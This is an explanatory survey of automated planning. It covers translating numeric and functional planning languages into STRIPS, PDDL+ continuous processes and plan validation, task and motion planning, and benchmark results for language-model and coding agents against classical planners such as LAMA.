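Bernhard Nebel proved in 2000 that no translation removing conditional effects from a classical planning language can keep the description polynomial in size and every plan within a fixed multiple of its original length. Conditional effects can be expressed using numbers, so translating numbers into pure STRIPS within those limits would contradict his result. Such a translation is possible if plans may grow polynomially.

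Complexity classes don't show this difference. Bounded numeric planning and propositional STRIPS planning are both PSPACE-complete, although STRIPS problems are much easier in practice.

### Three ways to count from −3 to 0

A translation can be small in theory and still be useless to a real planner. *Towards Practical Classical Planning Compilations of Numeric Planning* (2025), by Bonassi, Percassi and Scala, builds and tests three translations. It covers only problems where actions add or subtract constants and conditions are linear inequalities. This excludes the pour action, because the amount it moves depends on the state. It allows fractions, because a program can change the units so that every number is whole.

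Their program first rewrites every condition as a test of whether some variable is at least zero. For the condition x + 2y ≥ 5, it creates a variable z that always equals x + 2y − 5, and the condition becomes z ≥ 0. Any action that adds 1 to y now also adds 2 to z. Every condition in the translated problem then depends only on the sign of a variable.

Their example has one variable, v, which starts at −3. The only action adds 1, and the goal is v ≥ 0, so the plan is to apply the action three times. Here is how two of the encodings store the values:

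| Value of v | One-hot: the atom that is true | Binary digits |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | v is −3 | 101 |
| −2 | v is −2 | 110 |
| −1 | v is −1 | 111 |
| 0 | v is 0 | 000 |

The one-hot encoding has an atom for every value, as in the jug example, and exactly one is true at a time. It also has an atom for "v is at least 0" and one for overflow. The action has a conditional effect for each value. If v is −3, the action deletes "v is −3" and adds "v is −2", and so on. If v is −1, the action also makes "v is at least 0" true. If v is 0, the action sets the overflow atom, which blocks all further actions and the goal.

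The binary encoding uses a standard format in which the three digits count as −4, 2 and 1, so 101 means −4 + 1 = −3. A number is negative exactly when its leftmost digit is 1, so the goal is that this digit is 0. To add, the encoding copies a circuit called a full adder, which works like addition on paper. In each column, it adds the two digits and any carry from the right, outputs one digit and passes on a new carry.

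A classical action cannot store a carry in the middle of a step. The condition for each digit must therefore specify how to calculate the carry from all the digits to its right, and these conditions become very long when there are many digits.

The third encoding solves this with axioms, which are rules that derive extra atoms from the current state. Adding 1 to a three-digit number takes five main rules, with digit 0 on the right:

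```
carry0  ←  digit0 is 1
carry1  ←  carry0 is 1 and digit1 is 1
new0    ←  digit0 is 0
new1    ←  digit1 and carry0 are different
new2    ←  digit2 and carry1 are different
```

For 101, carry0 is 1 and carry1 is 0, so the new digits are 110, which is −2. Each rule uses at most one earlier carry by name, so it doesn't have to repeat that carry's calculation. The action then replaces the old digits with the new ones.

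One competition domain in the tests needed 17 binary digits for each number, while a one-hot encoding of the same range takes 131,072 atoms for every variable.

### When the translation pays off

Bonassi and colleagues tested the encodings on 280 tasks from 14 domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition. They gave the translated tasks to LAMA, a leading classical planner, and the original ones to three planners with built-in support for numbers. Each run had 30 minutes, including the time for translation. They called a domain strongly numeric if more than half of its variables were numbers and mildly numeric otherwise. The table gives the number of tasks solved:

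| Planner | Strongly numeric (160) | Mildly numeric (120) | All (280) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA, one-hot | 37 | 59 | 96 |
| LAMA, binary | 33 | 59 | 92 |
| LAMA, binary with axioms | 43 | 74 | 117 |
| NLM-CutPlan | 65 | 53 | 118 |
| PATTY | 132 | 63 | 195 |
| ENHSP | 122 | 86 | 208 |

The plain binary encoding, which is the closest to Gigante and Scala's construction, did slightly worse than one-hot encoding, which lists every value. With axioms added, the binary encoding was the best of the three, or tied for best, in 12 of the 14 domains. One-hot encoding did best in the other two, where the numbers needed only seven or eight binary digits.

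On strongly numeric tasks, the best numeric planner solved three times as many as LAMA with axioms. On mildly numeric tasks, LAMA with axioms came second. It solved all 20 tasks in a delivery domain where only 2% of the variables were numbers, while PATTY solved five. It also solved 15 of 20 tasks in Settlers, a domain about building an economy, where NLM-CutPlan and ENHSP solved two each. PATTY couldn't run Settlers, which lowers its total for mildly numeric tasks.

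LAMA does well when true-or-false facts make up most of the problem, because its heuristics can use them to guide the search. In strongly numeric problems, most of the useful information is in the arithmetic, which the translation breaks up into binary digits. Changing 011 to 100 adds only one to the number but changes all three digits, so a planner with no other guidance is unlikely to treat it as a small step.

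### "No plan" means no plan within the range

A program must choose a range for each number before translating the problem. Bonassi and colleagues based these ranges on the largest constant in the actions, the initial state and the goal. This is a sensible guess, but a plan may need larger numbers.

Suppose a gardener has to water ten plants with three litres each. Each fill adds three litres to the tank, and the gardener can't return to the tap after leaving it. The gardener can solve this by filling the tank ten times and then watering the plants. But the largest constant in the description is 3, so the rule allows three binary digits, which cover only −4 to 3. The tank can't hold 30 litres in the translated problem, so a planner will correctly report that this version has no plan.

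Limiting numbers to a chosen range does not invalidate the plans a planner finds. Each translated action stands for exactly one original action, so a validator can check these plans against the original numeric description. However, a certificate of unsolvability for the translated problem proves only that no plan keeps every number within that range.

The range also affects claims about the best plan, since a better plan may need a number outside it. Bonassi and colleagues therefore call their optimal planning results only indicative. The optimal planner SymK solved 23 translated tasks with axioms, 15 with plain binary and none with one-hot, while a numeric planner solved 86 of the original tasks.

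One remedy is to prove that no number can leave the range. Wang and Abdulaziz's certifying system for problems with durations does this by tracking an interval for each variable. Suppose a tank starts empty, and an action adds two litres if the tank holds at most six. The interval starts as 0 to 0 and grows to 0 to 2, then 0 to 4, and eventually 0 to 8, where it stops because the action can't be applied above six litres. To avoid many small steps, the program can jump ahead to values from a prepared list. Since the true amount can never exceed eight, a proof that no plan exists within this range also covers the original problem. For the gardener's tank, which has no stated capacity, the interval would keep growing.

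A range that is part of the original problem causes no such gap. A jug that holds eight litres can't hold nine, so a plan that needs nine is invalid in the original problem too.

### Functions that return objects

PDDL2.1 has no functions that return objects. In a commentary on Fox and Long, Drew McDermott argued that adding them would make PDDL easier to use for realistic problems, often with little extra work for planners. Héctor Geffner's *Functional Strips* (2000) had already proposed a planning language with such functions.

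In Functional STRIPS, a state gives each function a value for each combination of listed objects. For example, loc(A) = B means that block A is on block B. This action moves block b onto block c:

```
move(b, c)
  preconditions:  clear(b), clear(c)
  effects:        loc(b) := c
                  clear(loc(b)) := true
                  clear(c) := false
```

The second effect clears the block that b was standing on before the move, because the program looks up loc(b) in the old state. *Modeling and Computation in Planning* (Francès and Geffner, 2015) gives this example without the last effect, which is necessary if only one block can stand on another.

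A STRIPS version needs the old location as a third parameter so that the action can delete the right atom. With ten blocks, there are 90 ways to move one block onto another in the functional version and 720 in the STRIPS version. In any given state, most of those 720 have the wrong starting location.

Functional STRIPS avoids both problems that Fox and Long raised with such functions. Every function returns a value from a finite list, so no new objects can appear, and the current state always determines which object a phrase such as "the block on top of A" refers to.

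Functions are especially useful for goals that compare objects. Suppose three blocks are on a grid with 100 cells, and blocks 2 and 3 should end up together, with block 1 somewhere else. In Functional STRIPS, this goal is

loc(b2) = loc(b3) and loc(b1) ≠ loc(b2)

The goal has 100 × 99 = 9,900 cases when written as a list of alternatives with named cells. It has about nine billion if five groups of blocks must all be in different cells. Francès and Geffner avoided this growth in their experiments with standard planners by adding actions and conditional effects. So a function-free description of manageable size exists, but someone has to devise it.

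The choice of language can also affect how well a planner searches. Suppose ten counters all start at 0, each action raises or lowers one counter by 1, and the goal is for every counter to be lower than the next. The shortest plan leaves the first counter at 0, raises the second to 1, the third to 2 and so on, which takes 45 actions. In a function-free version, the goal is a list of nine separate atoms such as less(1, 2). The planner FF estimates that nine actions are enough. It ignores delete effects, so a counter that has reached 1 still counts as being at 0, and raising each of the last nine counters once makes every goal atom true.

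With functions, a planner can check whether a single choice of values satisfies all nine inequalities, and the estimate rises to 45. That check can be very slow, so the planner FS, which Francès and Geffner describe in *Effective Planning with More Expressive Languages* (2016), uses a faster approximation. They compared FS with FF on 286 problems from seven sets, which they chose to show the advantages of functions. FS solved 178 problems and FF solved 164. FS solved more in five of the seven sets and generally found shorter plans. On the problems about grouping blocks by colour that both planners solved, FS's plans averaged 44 actions and FF's averaged 424. FF did better on one of the Sokoban sets, solving 53 problems to FS's 34, because FS takes much longer to evaluate each state.

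In *Effective Planning with Expressive Languages*, Francès Medina (2017) recalls being perplexed on first finding that representing even "the simplest of concepts (a number, a function) requires some involved workaround" in standard planning languages. This helped motivate the research.

### The 15-puzzle as an array

The 15-puzzle is a 4×4 grid with 15 numbered tiles and one empty cell. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the empty cell. In *Compiling Expressive Planning with Data Types* (2026), Davesa, Espasa and colleagues use it to compare PDDL with their own, richer language. In PDDL, a move to the right looks roughly like this:

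```
move-right(t, r, c, d)
  preconditions:  grid(t, r, c), empty(r, d), next(c, d)
  delete:         grid(t, r, c), empty(r, d)
  add:            grid(t, r, d), empty(r, c)
```

The parameters are the tile, its row, its column and the next column. Rows and columns are objects without any arithmetic, so the description has to list which column follows which. In the richer language, the grid is an array of numbers from 0 to 15, with 0 for the empty cell:

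```
move_right(row from 0 to 3, col from 0 to 2)
  preconditions:  grid[row, col] > 0,  grid[row, col + 1] = 0
  effects:        grid[row, col] := 0
                  grid[row, col + 1] := old value of grid[row, col]
```

In this version, the action copies whatever number is in the cell, so it doesn't have to name the tile. There are 12 possible moves to the right, compared with 180 in the PDDL version after the planner discards pairs of columns that aren't neighbours.

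A series of small compilers then removes the new features one at a time. The first creates a separate action for each row and column, so that col + 1 becomes an ordinary number, and discards any action that would reach outside the grid. The second replaces the array with a function from positions to values, and the third turns the values into named objects. Another option is to store each cell's value in binary, with one atom per digit. Four atoms can represent the numbers 0 to 15, so the 16-cell grid needs 64 atoms, and writing a 5 into a cell sets its four digits to 0101.

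The language also has sets and counting. A set becomes one atom for each possible member, such as "parcel 7 is in the set", which adds little to the problem. Counting can add far more. One compiler replaces a condition such as "at least 10 of these 20 parcels have arrived" with a list of all the ways to satisfy it, and there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 parcels out of 20. In two of the test domains, problems with 20 objects took more than ten minutes to compile. Another compiler gives each parcel a variable that is 0 or 1 and adds up the variables, which leaves the arithmetic to a numeric planner or a further compiler.

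The language still has limits. The position in an array can depend on an action's parameters but not on the state, so "the cell whose number is stored in x" is not allowed. Sets can contain only listed objects, not numbers or other sets.

### What a finite problem loses without functions

Any problem written in these richer languages can be rewritten without functions as long as each number has a finite range and each function returns listed objects. The crudest translation turns every complete state into one atom and every possible change from one state to another into one action. This works for any problem with finitely many states, but the 15-puzzle would need more than ten trillion atoms just for the positions that legal moves can reach. The hand-written PDDL version describes the same puzzle with a few short schemas, and the array version is shorter still. Leaving arrays and functions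 out of PDDL therefore makes descriptions of these problems longer and harder to write, but not impossible.

A shorter description isn't always better for the planner. Davesa and colleagues compared compiled and hand-written models in seven domains, using scores that give up to one point per problem, with more for better plans. For the first plan that the planner Fast Downward found, the hand-written 15-puzzle model scored 68.4 out of 100, and the better of the two compiled versions scored 55.9. When searching for provably shortest solutions, the planner SymK solved 37 puzzles with the binary compiled version and 32 with the hand-written one. In Labyrinth, where rows and columns of a maze can shift, the compiled model scored 33.1 out of 40 with Fast Downward, and the hand-written one scored 23.4. With the planner ENHSP, the compiled model scored zero and the hand-written one 19.3.

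Since the compilers are automatic, a user can write one description, generate several versions and keep the one that works best with a particular planner. Without them, the user would have to write and check every version by hand, and even one version is easy to get wrong. For Plotting, a puzzle game played on a grid of coloured blocks, Davesa and colleagues found several bugs in a published hand-written model and had to fix them before making the comparison.

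## A Mars lander and a robot arm: continuous time and continuous choices

A compiler can represent the water in a jug as nine named amounts because pouring happens in one step, and only the amounts before and after it matter. A battery is harder to describe this way because its charge keeps changing while a camera runs, and the charge can drop too low at a moment when no action starts or ends. A robot arm poses a different problem because it can grip a stick at infinitely many points and angles, and a plan that doesn't specify the grip may be impossible to carry out.

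The battery example comes from Beagle 2, a British probe that landed on Mars in 2003. Fox and Long (2006), in *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning*, use a simplified version of it to introduce PDDL+, an extension of PDDL for continuous change. Their lander has to make two observations before its radio link opens. It can prepare for both with one long action, or for each with a shorter action that needs more power. The battery must never fall below a safety level, because the lander has to heat its instruments through the night.

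### Actions that take time

An action with a duration is called a durative action. Its conditions can apply at the start, at the end or throughout, and its effects happen at the start or the end. The lander's first observation looks roughly like this:

```
observe1
  duration:             obs1Time
  condition at start:   equipment free, ready for observation 1
  condition throughout: charge > safeLevel, radio link not yet open
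  effects at start:     equipment busy, power demand rises by obs1-rate
  effects at end:       equipment free, power demand falls by obs1-rate,
                        observation 1 done
```

A plan gives each action a starting time, and actions can overlap if their conditions allow it.

Durations alone can often be translated into classical planning. *Complexity of Concurrent Temporal Planning* (Rintanen, 2007) does this with one counter for each action. Starting a 90-minute observation sets its counter to 90. "Time passes" actions lower all the running counters together by 1, 2, 4, 8 or more minutes, but never skip past the end of an action. Each counter has a finite range, so a few true-or-false atoms can store it.

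This works if every duration is constant and no action overlaps with another copy of itself. Planning is then PSPACE-complete, like propositional classical planning. If copies can overlap, one counter per action isn't enough. Suppose a message takes 20 minutes to reach Mars and the lander's operators can send one every second. Up to 1,200 messages can be on their way at once, and the planner has to track when each one left. A duration written with n binary digits can be almost 2ⁿ steps long, and at each step the operators either sent a message or didn't, which allows about 2^(2ⁿ) different situations. When actions can overlap with themselves, planning is EXPSPACE-hard, so no short translation into propositional planning exists. But Rintanen looked through research papers and planning competitions and found no problem that needed an action to overlap with itself.

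His translation leaves out continuous change, so it can't represent the lander's battery.

### Processes and events

PDDL+ separates what the planner does from what the world does. The planner chooses the actions. A process changes numbers continuously for as long as its conditions hold, and an event happens as soon as its conditions hold. The lander has four processes:

| Process | Runs when | What changes |
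|---|---|---|
| generating | it is day | solar power follows the height of the sun |
| charging | it is day and supply exceeds demand | charge rises |
| discharging | demand exceeds supply | charge falls |
| night operations | it is night | the heater drains the battery |

Two events, daybreak and nightfall, switch between day and night. The planner can't prevent nightfall, but it can affect charging and discharging by deciding when to run the instruments.

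A PDDL+ plan lists only the actions. In PDDL2.1, which has no processes or events, the planner has to add charging and discharging as actions and start each one exactly when the previous one ends. Fox and Long give an example with two instrument actions in which this adds 28 more actions to the plan.

Durative actions can be rewritten using these parts. One action starts a clock, a process advances it, and a second action stops it when it reaches the required duration. If the condition that must hold throughout the durative action becomes false, an event sets the clock past the required duration, so the second action can never happen. The plan is then invalid because the goal requires every clock to have stopped.

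### The lowest point of the battery

Let t be the number of hours since dawn, on a day with 15 hours of light. In the lander model, solar power changes at the rate

k × t × (4t² − 90t + 450)

where k is a constant. Adding up this change from dawn onwards gives

supply = k × t² × (15 − t)²

The supply is zero at dawn and at dusk, and highest at midday.

To keep the arithmetic simple, let k be 1/108 and measure power in percentage points of battery charge per hour. Suppose the battery is at 45% at dawn, the instruments draw a steady 12 points per hour for the next six hours, and the safety level is 25%.

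At first there is little sunlight, so the battery discharges. This continues until the supply reaches 12, which happens when t × (15 − t) = 36, three hours after dawn. Up to that moment,

charge = 45 − 12t + (t⁵/5 − 7.5t⁴ + 75t³)/108

At t = 3 the battery's charge is 22.6%, and after that it recharges. In the model, the charging rate is proportional to both the spare power and the room left in the battery. With a constant of 0.01, the charge reaches 39.6% after six hours.

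The plan is invalid because the charge is below 25% for almost two hours during the observation. A validator that checked the charge only at the start and end, when it is 45% and 39.6%, would accept the plan. In a similar case from Fox and Long, a battery that begins at 45% sinks to about 20% at 2.95 hours after dawn, when the rising supply meets the demand. No action starts or ends at that moment.

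Dividing time into steps gives an approximate answer. With one-hour steps, the lowest charge is 17.1% if the writer uses the supply at the start of each hour and 29.1% if they use the supply at the end. The true figure is 22.6%. One-minute steps narrow the gap between the two estimates from 12 percentage points to 0.2, but require many more steps and charge levels. A cautious writer can use the lower estimate, but will then reject some plans that would have worked.

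Such caution can be expensive. Fox and Long cite Boddy and Johnson's work on oil refineries, where the contents of tanks change while the plant runs. In a refinery producing half a million barrels a day, losing 1% of efficiency to approximation could cost $250,000 a day.

### What a validator can calculate

To check a plan with processes, a validator first splits the timeline wherever an action starts or ends, an event happens, or a process switches on or off. The same processes run throughout each piece, so every quantity follows one formula there. The validator then uses these formulas to check whether any quantity crosses a limit.

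For polynomials, a program can answer this exactly. It subtracts the limit from the formula and looks for roots, where the result is zero. By Descartes' rule of signs, the number of positive roots is at most the number of sign changes in the coefficients. With no sign changes there are no positive roots, and with one there is exactly one. With more, the answer is uncertain, so the program splits the time interval, rewrites the polynomial for each part and counts again. For the lander's first three hours, it finds that the charge passes 25% once, a little after two hours.

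Doing this for every formula in a plan is harder. An early version of VAL, the standard plan validator, could guarantee a verdict only if every continuous effect was linear, or if every effect was polynomial and no condition that had to hold throughout an action involved a degree above two. The lander's charge has degree five, so the guarantee would not cover a plan in which the charge had to meet such a condition.

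The formula for the recharging phase contains an exponential, so it isn't polynomial. A program can calculate the charge to as many digits as it needs, but may be unable to determine whether the charge crosses the limit if the two are extremely close. Rounding errors can also carry over from one piece to the next. If an event happens after √2 hours, a program that stores the time as a decimal will start the next piece slightly too early or too late. Fox and Long consider numerical approximation good enough for realistic problems, and VAL uses it to check their lander plans.

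### When checking a plan may never end

With function symbols or unlimited numbers, a planner might search forever, but a validator could still check any plan it was given. In PDDL+, even checking is undecidable. Fox and Long prove this with a counter program like the one Helmert used for numeric planning, except that each instruction is an event instead of an action. The plan has a single action, which starts the program, and the events then follow automatically. The goal is for the program to halt, so the plan is valid exactly when the program halts, which no validator can determine in every case.

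In PDDL2.1, the plan would have to list every step of the program, so a validator would have only a finite list to check. PDDL+ plans are shorter because they leave out events, which the validator has to compute. In practice, Fox and Long avoid the problem by forbidding chains of events that trigger one another and by restricting formulas to polynomials and some exponentials.

Finding a plan is undecidable too. Fox and Long show this by translating PDDL+ into hybrid automata, which engineers use to model digital controllers of physical equipment. A hybrid automaton has a finite number of modes, such as "day, charging" and "day, discharging", with equations for how each quantity changes in each mode. Engineers usually want to know whether the system can reach a dangerous state. Planning is the same problem with a goal state in place of the dangerous one, and no program can solve it for every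 hybrid automaton.

The question is decidable in some special cases. One is the timed automaton, in which every quantity is a clock, all clocks run at the same speed, and an action can only reset them to zero. The clocks can show infinitely many times, but these fall into finitely many groups, and a program can treat all the times in a group alike. The question is also decidable if quantities change at different constant rates, provided each is reset whenever its rate changes.

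A battery breaks this last rule. Switching off a camera changes how fast the battery drains but doesn't reset its charge. Another decidable kind of automaton can keep a running total without resetting it, such as the cost of landing aircraft early or late, but no action may depend on that total. Such an automaton could record how much charge the lander has used, but could not prevent an observation when the battery is low.

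### A valid plan that a robot can't carry out

In a simulated task called StickButton, a robot has to press buttons, some of which are too high to reach without a stick. Merler, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, use it in a study of AI agents that write robot programs. A simple function-free description needs two schemas:

```
pick(s)
  preconditions:  hand empty
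  effects:        robot holds s

press(b, s)
  preconditions:  robot holds s
  effects:        b pressed
```

The plan pick(stick), press(button, stick) is valid. Suppose the hand can reach a height of 100 cm, the stick is 60 cm long and the button is at 150 cm. If the robot holds the stick by its lower end, the tip reaches 160 cm. If it holds the stick halfway up, the tip reaches only 130 cm. The stick is beside a wall that leaves no room for the hand at the lower end, so neither grip works.

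The robot has to grip the stick from the side, put it down away from the wall, pick it up again by the lower end and then press the button. The geometry therefore changes the number of steps in the plan from two to four, as well as adding details.

The writer could name the two grips as objects and list where each is possible, but the stick can lie at any distance from the wall, and the hand can approach it from any angle. Even with only ten settings per joint, a seven-joint arm has ten million positions, and it also needs a collision-free path between them. PDDL2.1 excludes actions with such continuous choices because it doesn't allow numbers as arguments.

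### From samples to named objects

Planning that combines the choice of actions with the choice of grips, positions and paths is called task and motion planning. A common approach is to let separate programs, called samplers, propose values for a discrete planner to use. PDDLStream, which Caelan Garrett, Tomás Lozano-Pérez and Leslie Kaelbling presented in 2020, is a well-known system of this kind. For the stick, it might use four samplers:

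- one proposes a grip on the stick
- one proposes a place to put it
- one looks for joint angles that bring the hand to a given grip at a given place
- one looks for a path between two arm positions without collisions

Each value that a sampler returns gets a name and becomes an ordinary object. The object g1 stands for a particular angle and height, but the planner needs only atoms such as reachable(g1, p0), which means that the arm can use grip g1 when the stick is at p0.

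Suppose the first round of sampling finds the side grip g1 and the lower grip g2, but only g1 is reachable at the stick's starting place, p0. A classical planner searches the resulting finite problem and finds no plan. The second round adds a place p1, away from the wall, where both grips are reachable. The planner now finds this plan (leaving out the paths):

```
1. pick(stick, g1, p0)
2. place(stick, g1, p1)
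3. pick(stick, g2, p1)
4. press(button, g2)
```

Drawing many samples that the plan never uses wastes time. PDDLStream can also plan first, with placeholders such as "some grip on the stick", and then run the samplers to find values that fit. If they can't find any, it searches for a different plan.

Each round is a finite planning problem, so a complete planner will find a plan if the current samples allow one. But the samplers can always produce another object, much as a function symbol can always produce another term. If no plan exists, the rounds may go on forever. A failed round proves only that its samples weren't enough.

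If a plan exists, the usual guarantee is that the probability of failing to find it falls towards zero as the planner draws more samples. For example, if 1% of random places for the stick would work, the chance of missing all of them is 37% after 100 samples and 0.7% after 500. The guarantee only holds if the solution tolerates small errors. When a peg fits its hole at only one exact angle, random sampling has no chance of hitting it, and someone has to write a sampler that calculates the angle.

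A plan from such a system is also only as reliable as its geometric checks. A simple collision checker tests the arm at a series of points along its path, so it can miss a thin wire between two of them. Similarly, a validator that checks the battery only at the start and end of an observation can miss its lowest charge.

### Robot programs written by coding agents

Task and motion planners need a lot of work from experts, who have to write the schemas, the samplers and the robot's basic skills. Merler and colleagues tested whether coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs, could do without this expert work. They used 28 simulated environments, 25 from the KinDER benchmark and three from earlier work on PDDLStream.

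An agent received a description of the task and could try actions in the simulator, but couldn't see the simulator's code. It had a budget of $20 to write one program for the whole environment. The researchers then froze the program and ran it without a language model on 100 new problems, with a limit of 60 seconds each. They repeated this five times for each agent and environment. Including the other program-writing methods they tested, this came to 980 programs and 98,000 test runs.

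Planners written by experts were available for 16 of the environments. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in StickButton, in the three PDDLStream environments and on average:

| Environment | Expert-built planner | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StickButton | 36 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| Packing | 54 | 81 | 99 | 100 |
| Blocked | 74 | 75 | 38 | 99 |
| Rovers | 30 | 78 | 98 | 100 |
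| Average of 16 environments | 47 | 56 | 82 | 95 |

In Packing, Blocked and Rovers, the expert-built planner was PDDLStream itself. Its guarantee covers finding a plan eventually, not within 60 seconds, so the comparison doesn't contradict it. The planner also had to start from scratch on every problem, while the agents had worked out much of the solution in advance. Where the number of objects varied and a planner was available, the planners averaged 29 seconds per problem, compared with 2.1 for Opus's programs and 0.5 for Astra's.

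The agents learned a lot by experimenting. In a task that involved placing cubes on a shelf, Opus wrote a model of the robot arm from memory, then corrected the model by moving the arm while it held a cube. This reduced the typical error in the cube's position from 38.9 to 1.8 millimetres. In StickButton, Opus searched for problems with sticks beside walls and high buttons, and used them to test its program.

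A program that solves most problems in an environment may still fail on a whole class of them. In Blocked, the robot has to fetch either a block that other objects obstruct or, in problems that have one, a spare block from a distant table. One program by Sol solved all 80 test problems that had a spare block, but only three of the 20 that didn't. In a sorting task, Astra's programs used a rule that worked for four cubes and failed on every problem with 20 cubes. The average success rates don't show these failures, and the programs come with no proof of which problems they can solve.

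Some environments remained difficult for every agent. Across all 28 environments, Astra solved 86% of the problems and Opus 74%, but on three-dimensional tasks that depend on forces and friction, such as sweeping or pouring small objects, they solved 65% and 45%. Giving the agents the simulator's code raised the overall averages to 95% and 84%, partly because they no longer had to guess what counted as success.

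### Planning for satellites

Space missions combine both difficulties. A satellite charges and drains its battery as it orbits, and the planner must choose exact times and camera angles. *AstroReason-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on five kinds of space planning, such as sharing antenna time among missions and photographing large regions.

The constraints in these tasks depend on physical calculations. For instance, a satellite needs time to turn between two photographs, so it may be able to take either one but not both. If it can turn at up to 1° per second and speed up or slow down by 0.5° per second every second, a 30° turn takes 32 seconds, and the satellite then needs a few more seconds to settle.

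The first results, from January 2026, were mostly poor. In the antenna task, the score measures how much of the requested time missions don't get, so lower is better. The best agent scored 0.53, and a specialized optimization program scored 0.30. In the region-photography task, the best agent covered only 11% of the area, though the two simple scheduling programs in the comparison covered at most 3%. The agents often chose strips of land to photograph without first checking which way the satellites were flying.

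Another task was to connect two distant ground stations. Most agents looked for one satellite visible from both stations at once, which the curvature of the Earth usually makes impossible. One agent found no such satellite and concluded that no plan existed, but this was a guess based on the one method it had tried. Only one of the six models passed the signal along a chain of satellites, and it succeeded in two cases out of five.

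Newer models did much better on a later version of the benchmark, now called AstroAgentBench, which has seven kinds of task. Wang and colleagues found that the best agents beat the specialized programs on four of them. The best score for the antenna task fell to 0.234. Agents still trailed on two tasks, including one that requires pairs of photographs that together show a target in three dimensions. On that task, the best agent scored 0.689 for quality and the best specialized program scored 0.961. Results also varied between runs of the same system. On one observation task, Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 70 and 75 out of 100 in four cases and zero in the fifth, where it submitted an empty schedule.

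The agents could test their schedules with a checking program while they worked. As in PDDL+, a schedule contains only the chosen actions, and the checker calculates the consequences. The instructions for the observation task tell agents not to submit their own figures for power or visibility. To track the battery's charge, the checker divides time into segments and updates the charge after each one. For example, if the satellite uses 60 watts more than its solar panels supply for ten minutes, the battery loses 10 watt-hours. This method is exact if the power is constant within each segment, because the lowest charge is then always at the start or end of a segment. If the power changes during a segment, the checker can miss a brief drop below zero.

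## Language models against the planner LAMA

For several years, language models failed at very simple planning problems, so there was little reason to ask whether anyone would still need a planner if a model's plans passed a validator often enough. They have since caught up with the best classical planners on some competition problems, though they fail in different ways.

### Failures with five blocks

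Between 2022 and 2024, much of the evidence on whether language models can plan came from PlanBench, a set of tests by Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues. Its best-known problems come from Blocksworld, which involves rearranging stacks of toy blocks, and use at most five blocks. According to *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), the models' plans often looked plausible but failed validation, especially when testers replaced the names of actions and objects with meaningless ones. Plans got worse when a model was asked to criticize its own, but improved with feedback from a reliable external checker. In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can't plan by themselves and should only propose plans for such checkers to accept or reject.

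Models that write out long reasoning before they answer did better. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine models on 93 problems from five competition domains. The two best, o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking, each solved 63.4% of the problems, while the planner Fast Downward solved all but two.

### A harder test with 360 problems

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that this gap had closed. In the first version, from November 2025, GPT-5 was the strongest model and came close to LAMA. The May 2026 revision adds newer models.

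The study uses eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with 45 newly generated problems in each, as large as those in the competition. Some have hundreds of blocks and need more than 1,000 steps, whereas PlanBench's Blocksworld problems never need more than 16. Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt per problem and no tools, and VAL checked its plan. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each problem.

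The table shows the number of problems solved. Scorpion Maidu won the competition's main track for planners that may return any valid plan, however long. The last column shows the results when random strings replace all names in the same problems.

| Domain | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
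| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 18 | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 34 | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing crates) | 21 | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 15 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
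| All 360 problems | 204 | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

The older GPT-4.1 solved 20 problems and GPT-3.5 solved none, so most of the progress came within a single generation of models.

The totals are similar, but the planners and the models do well in different domains. In Spanner, a worker walks along a corridor to a gate, picking up spanners on the way, and needs one spanner for each loose nut at the gate. The worker can't walk back, so leaving a necessary spanner behind makes the goal impossible. LAMA relies partly on FF's method of ignoring delete effects, which treats the worker as still being at every place already passed, so its estimate doesn't reflect the mistake. Picking up every spanner on the way always works, and a model that finds this rule only has to write out the steps. Rovers has no such simple rule, and LAMA solved more than twice as many problems there as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

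A user could run both LAMA and a language model and keep any plan that the validator VAL accepts. Choosing the better of LAMA and Gemini 3.1 Pro in each domain already solves 281 of the 360 problems, 36 more than Gemini alone. The validator is what makes this safe, because a language model can return a wrong plan that looks like a right one, whereas a classical planner that fails usually runs out of time and returns nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 problems.

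The comparison gave the two sides unequal resources. The planners ran on one processor core and typically needed seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 problems, needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialized chips. The study also accepted plans of any length. Corrêa and colleagues note that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find a shortest plan.

Even so, language models sometimes find very short plans. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld problems designed so that a formula gives the length of the shortest plan. Each block on top of a target block takes two actions to remove, and each target block after the first takes two actions to stack. For two targets, one under seven blocks and the other under three, the shortest plan has 2 × 7 + 2 × 3 +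 2 = 22 actions.

In one series of these problems, LAMA began to fail or return overlong plans at about 25 target blocks. Gemini found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100, but it solved only about 58% of the series, and only 21% with a shortest plan. When two targets shared a tower, which makes the order of the moves matter more, it found a shortest plan for only 10%. The optimal planner in the comparison solved none of the problems, but it had only 60 seconds for each.

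For successful plans, Gemini's reasoning grew steadily by about 47 tokens (word fragments) for each additional step in the plan. This suggests that it had found a suitable method and was applying it block by block. A general planner doesn't have this method built in and has to search for a plan.

### Changing the names

Replacing "unstack" with another word throughout a problem changes only that word in the valid plans, so a classical planner solves the renamed problem exactly as before. Language models don't always do so, because they learn from text in which words have meanings.

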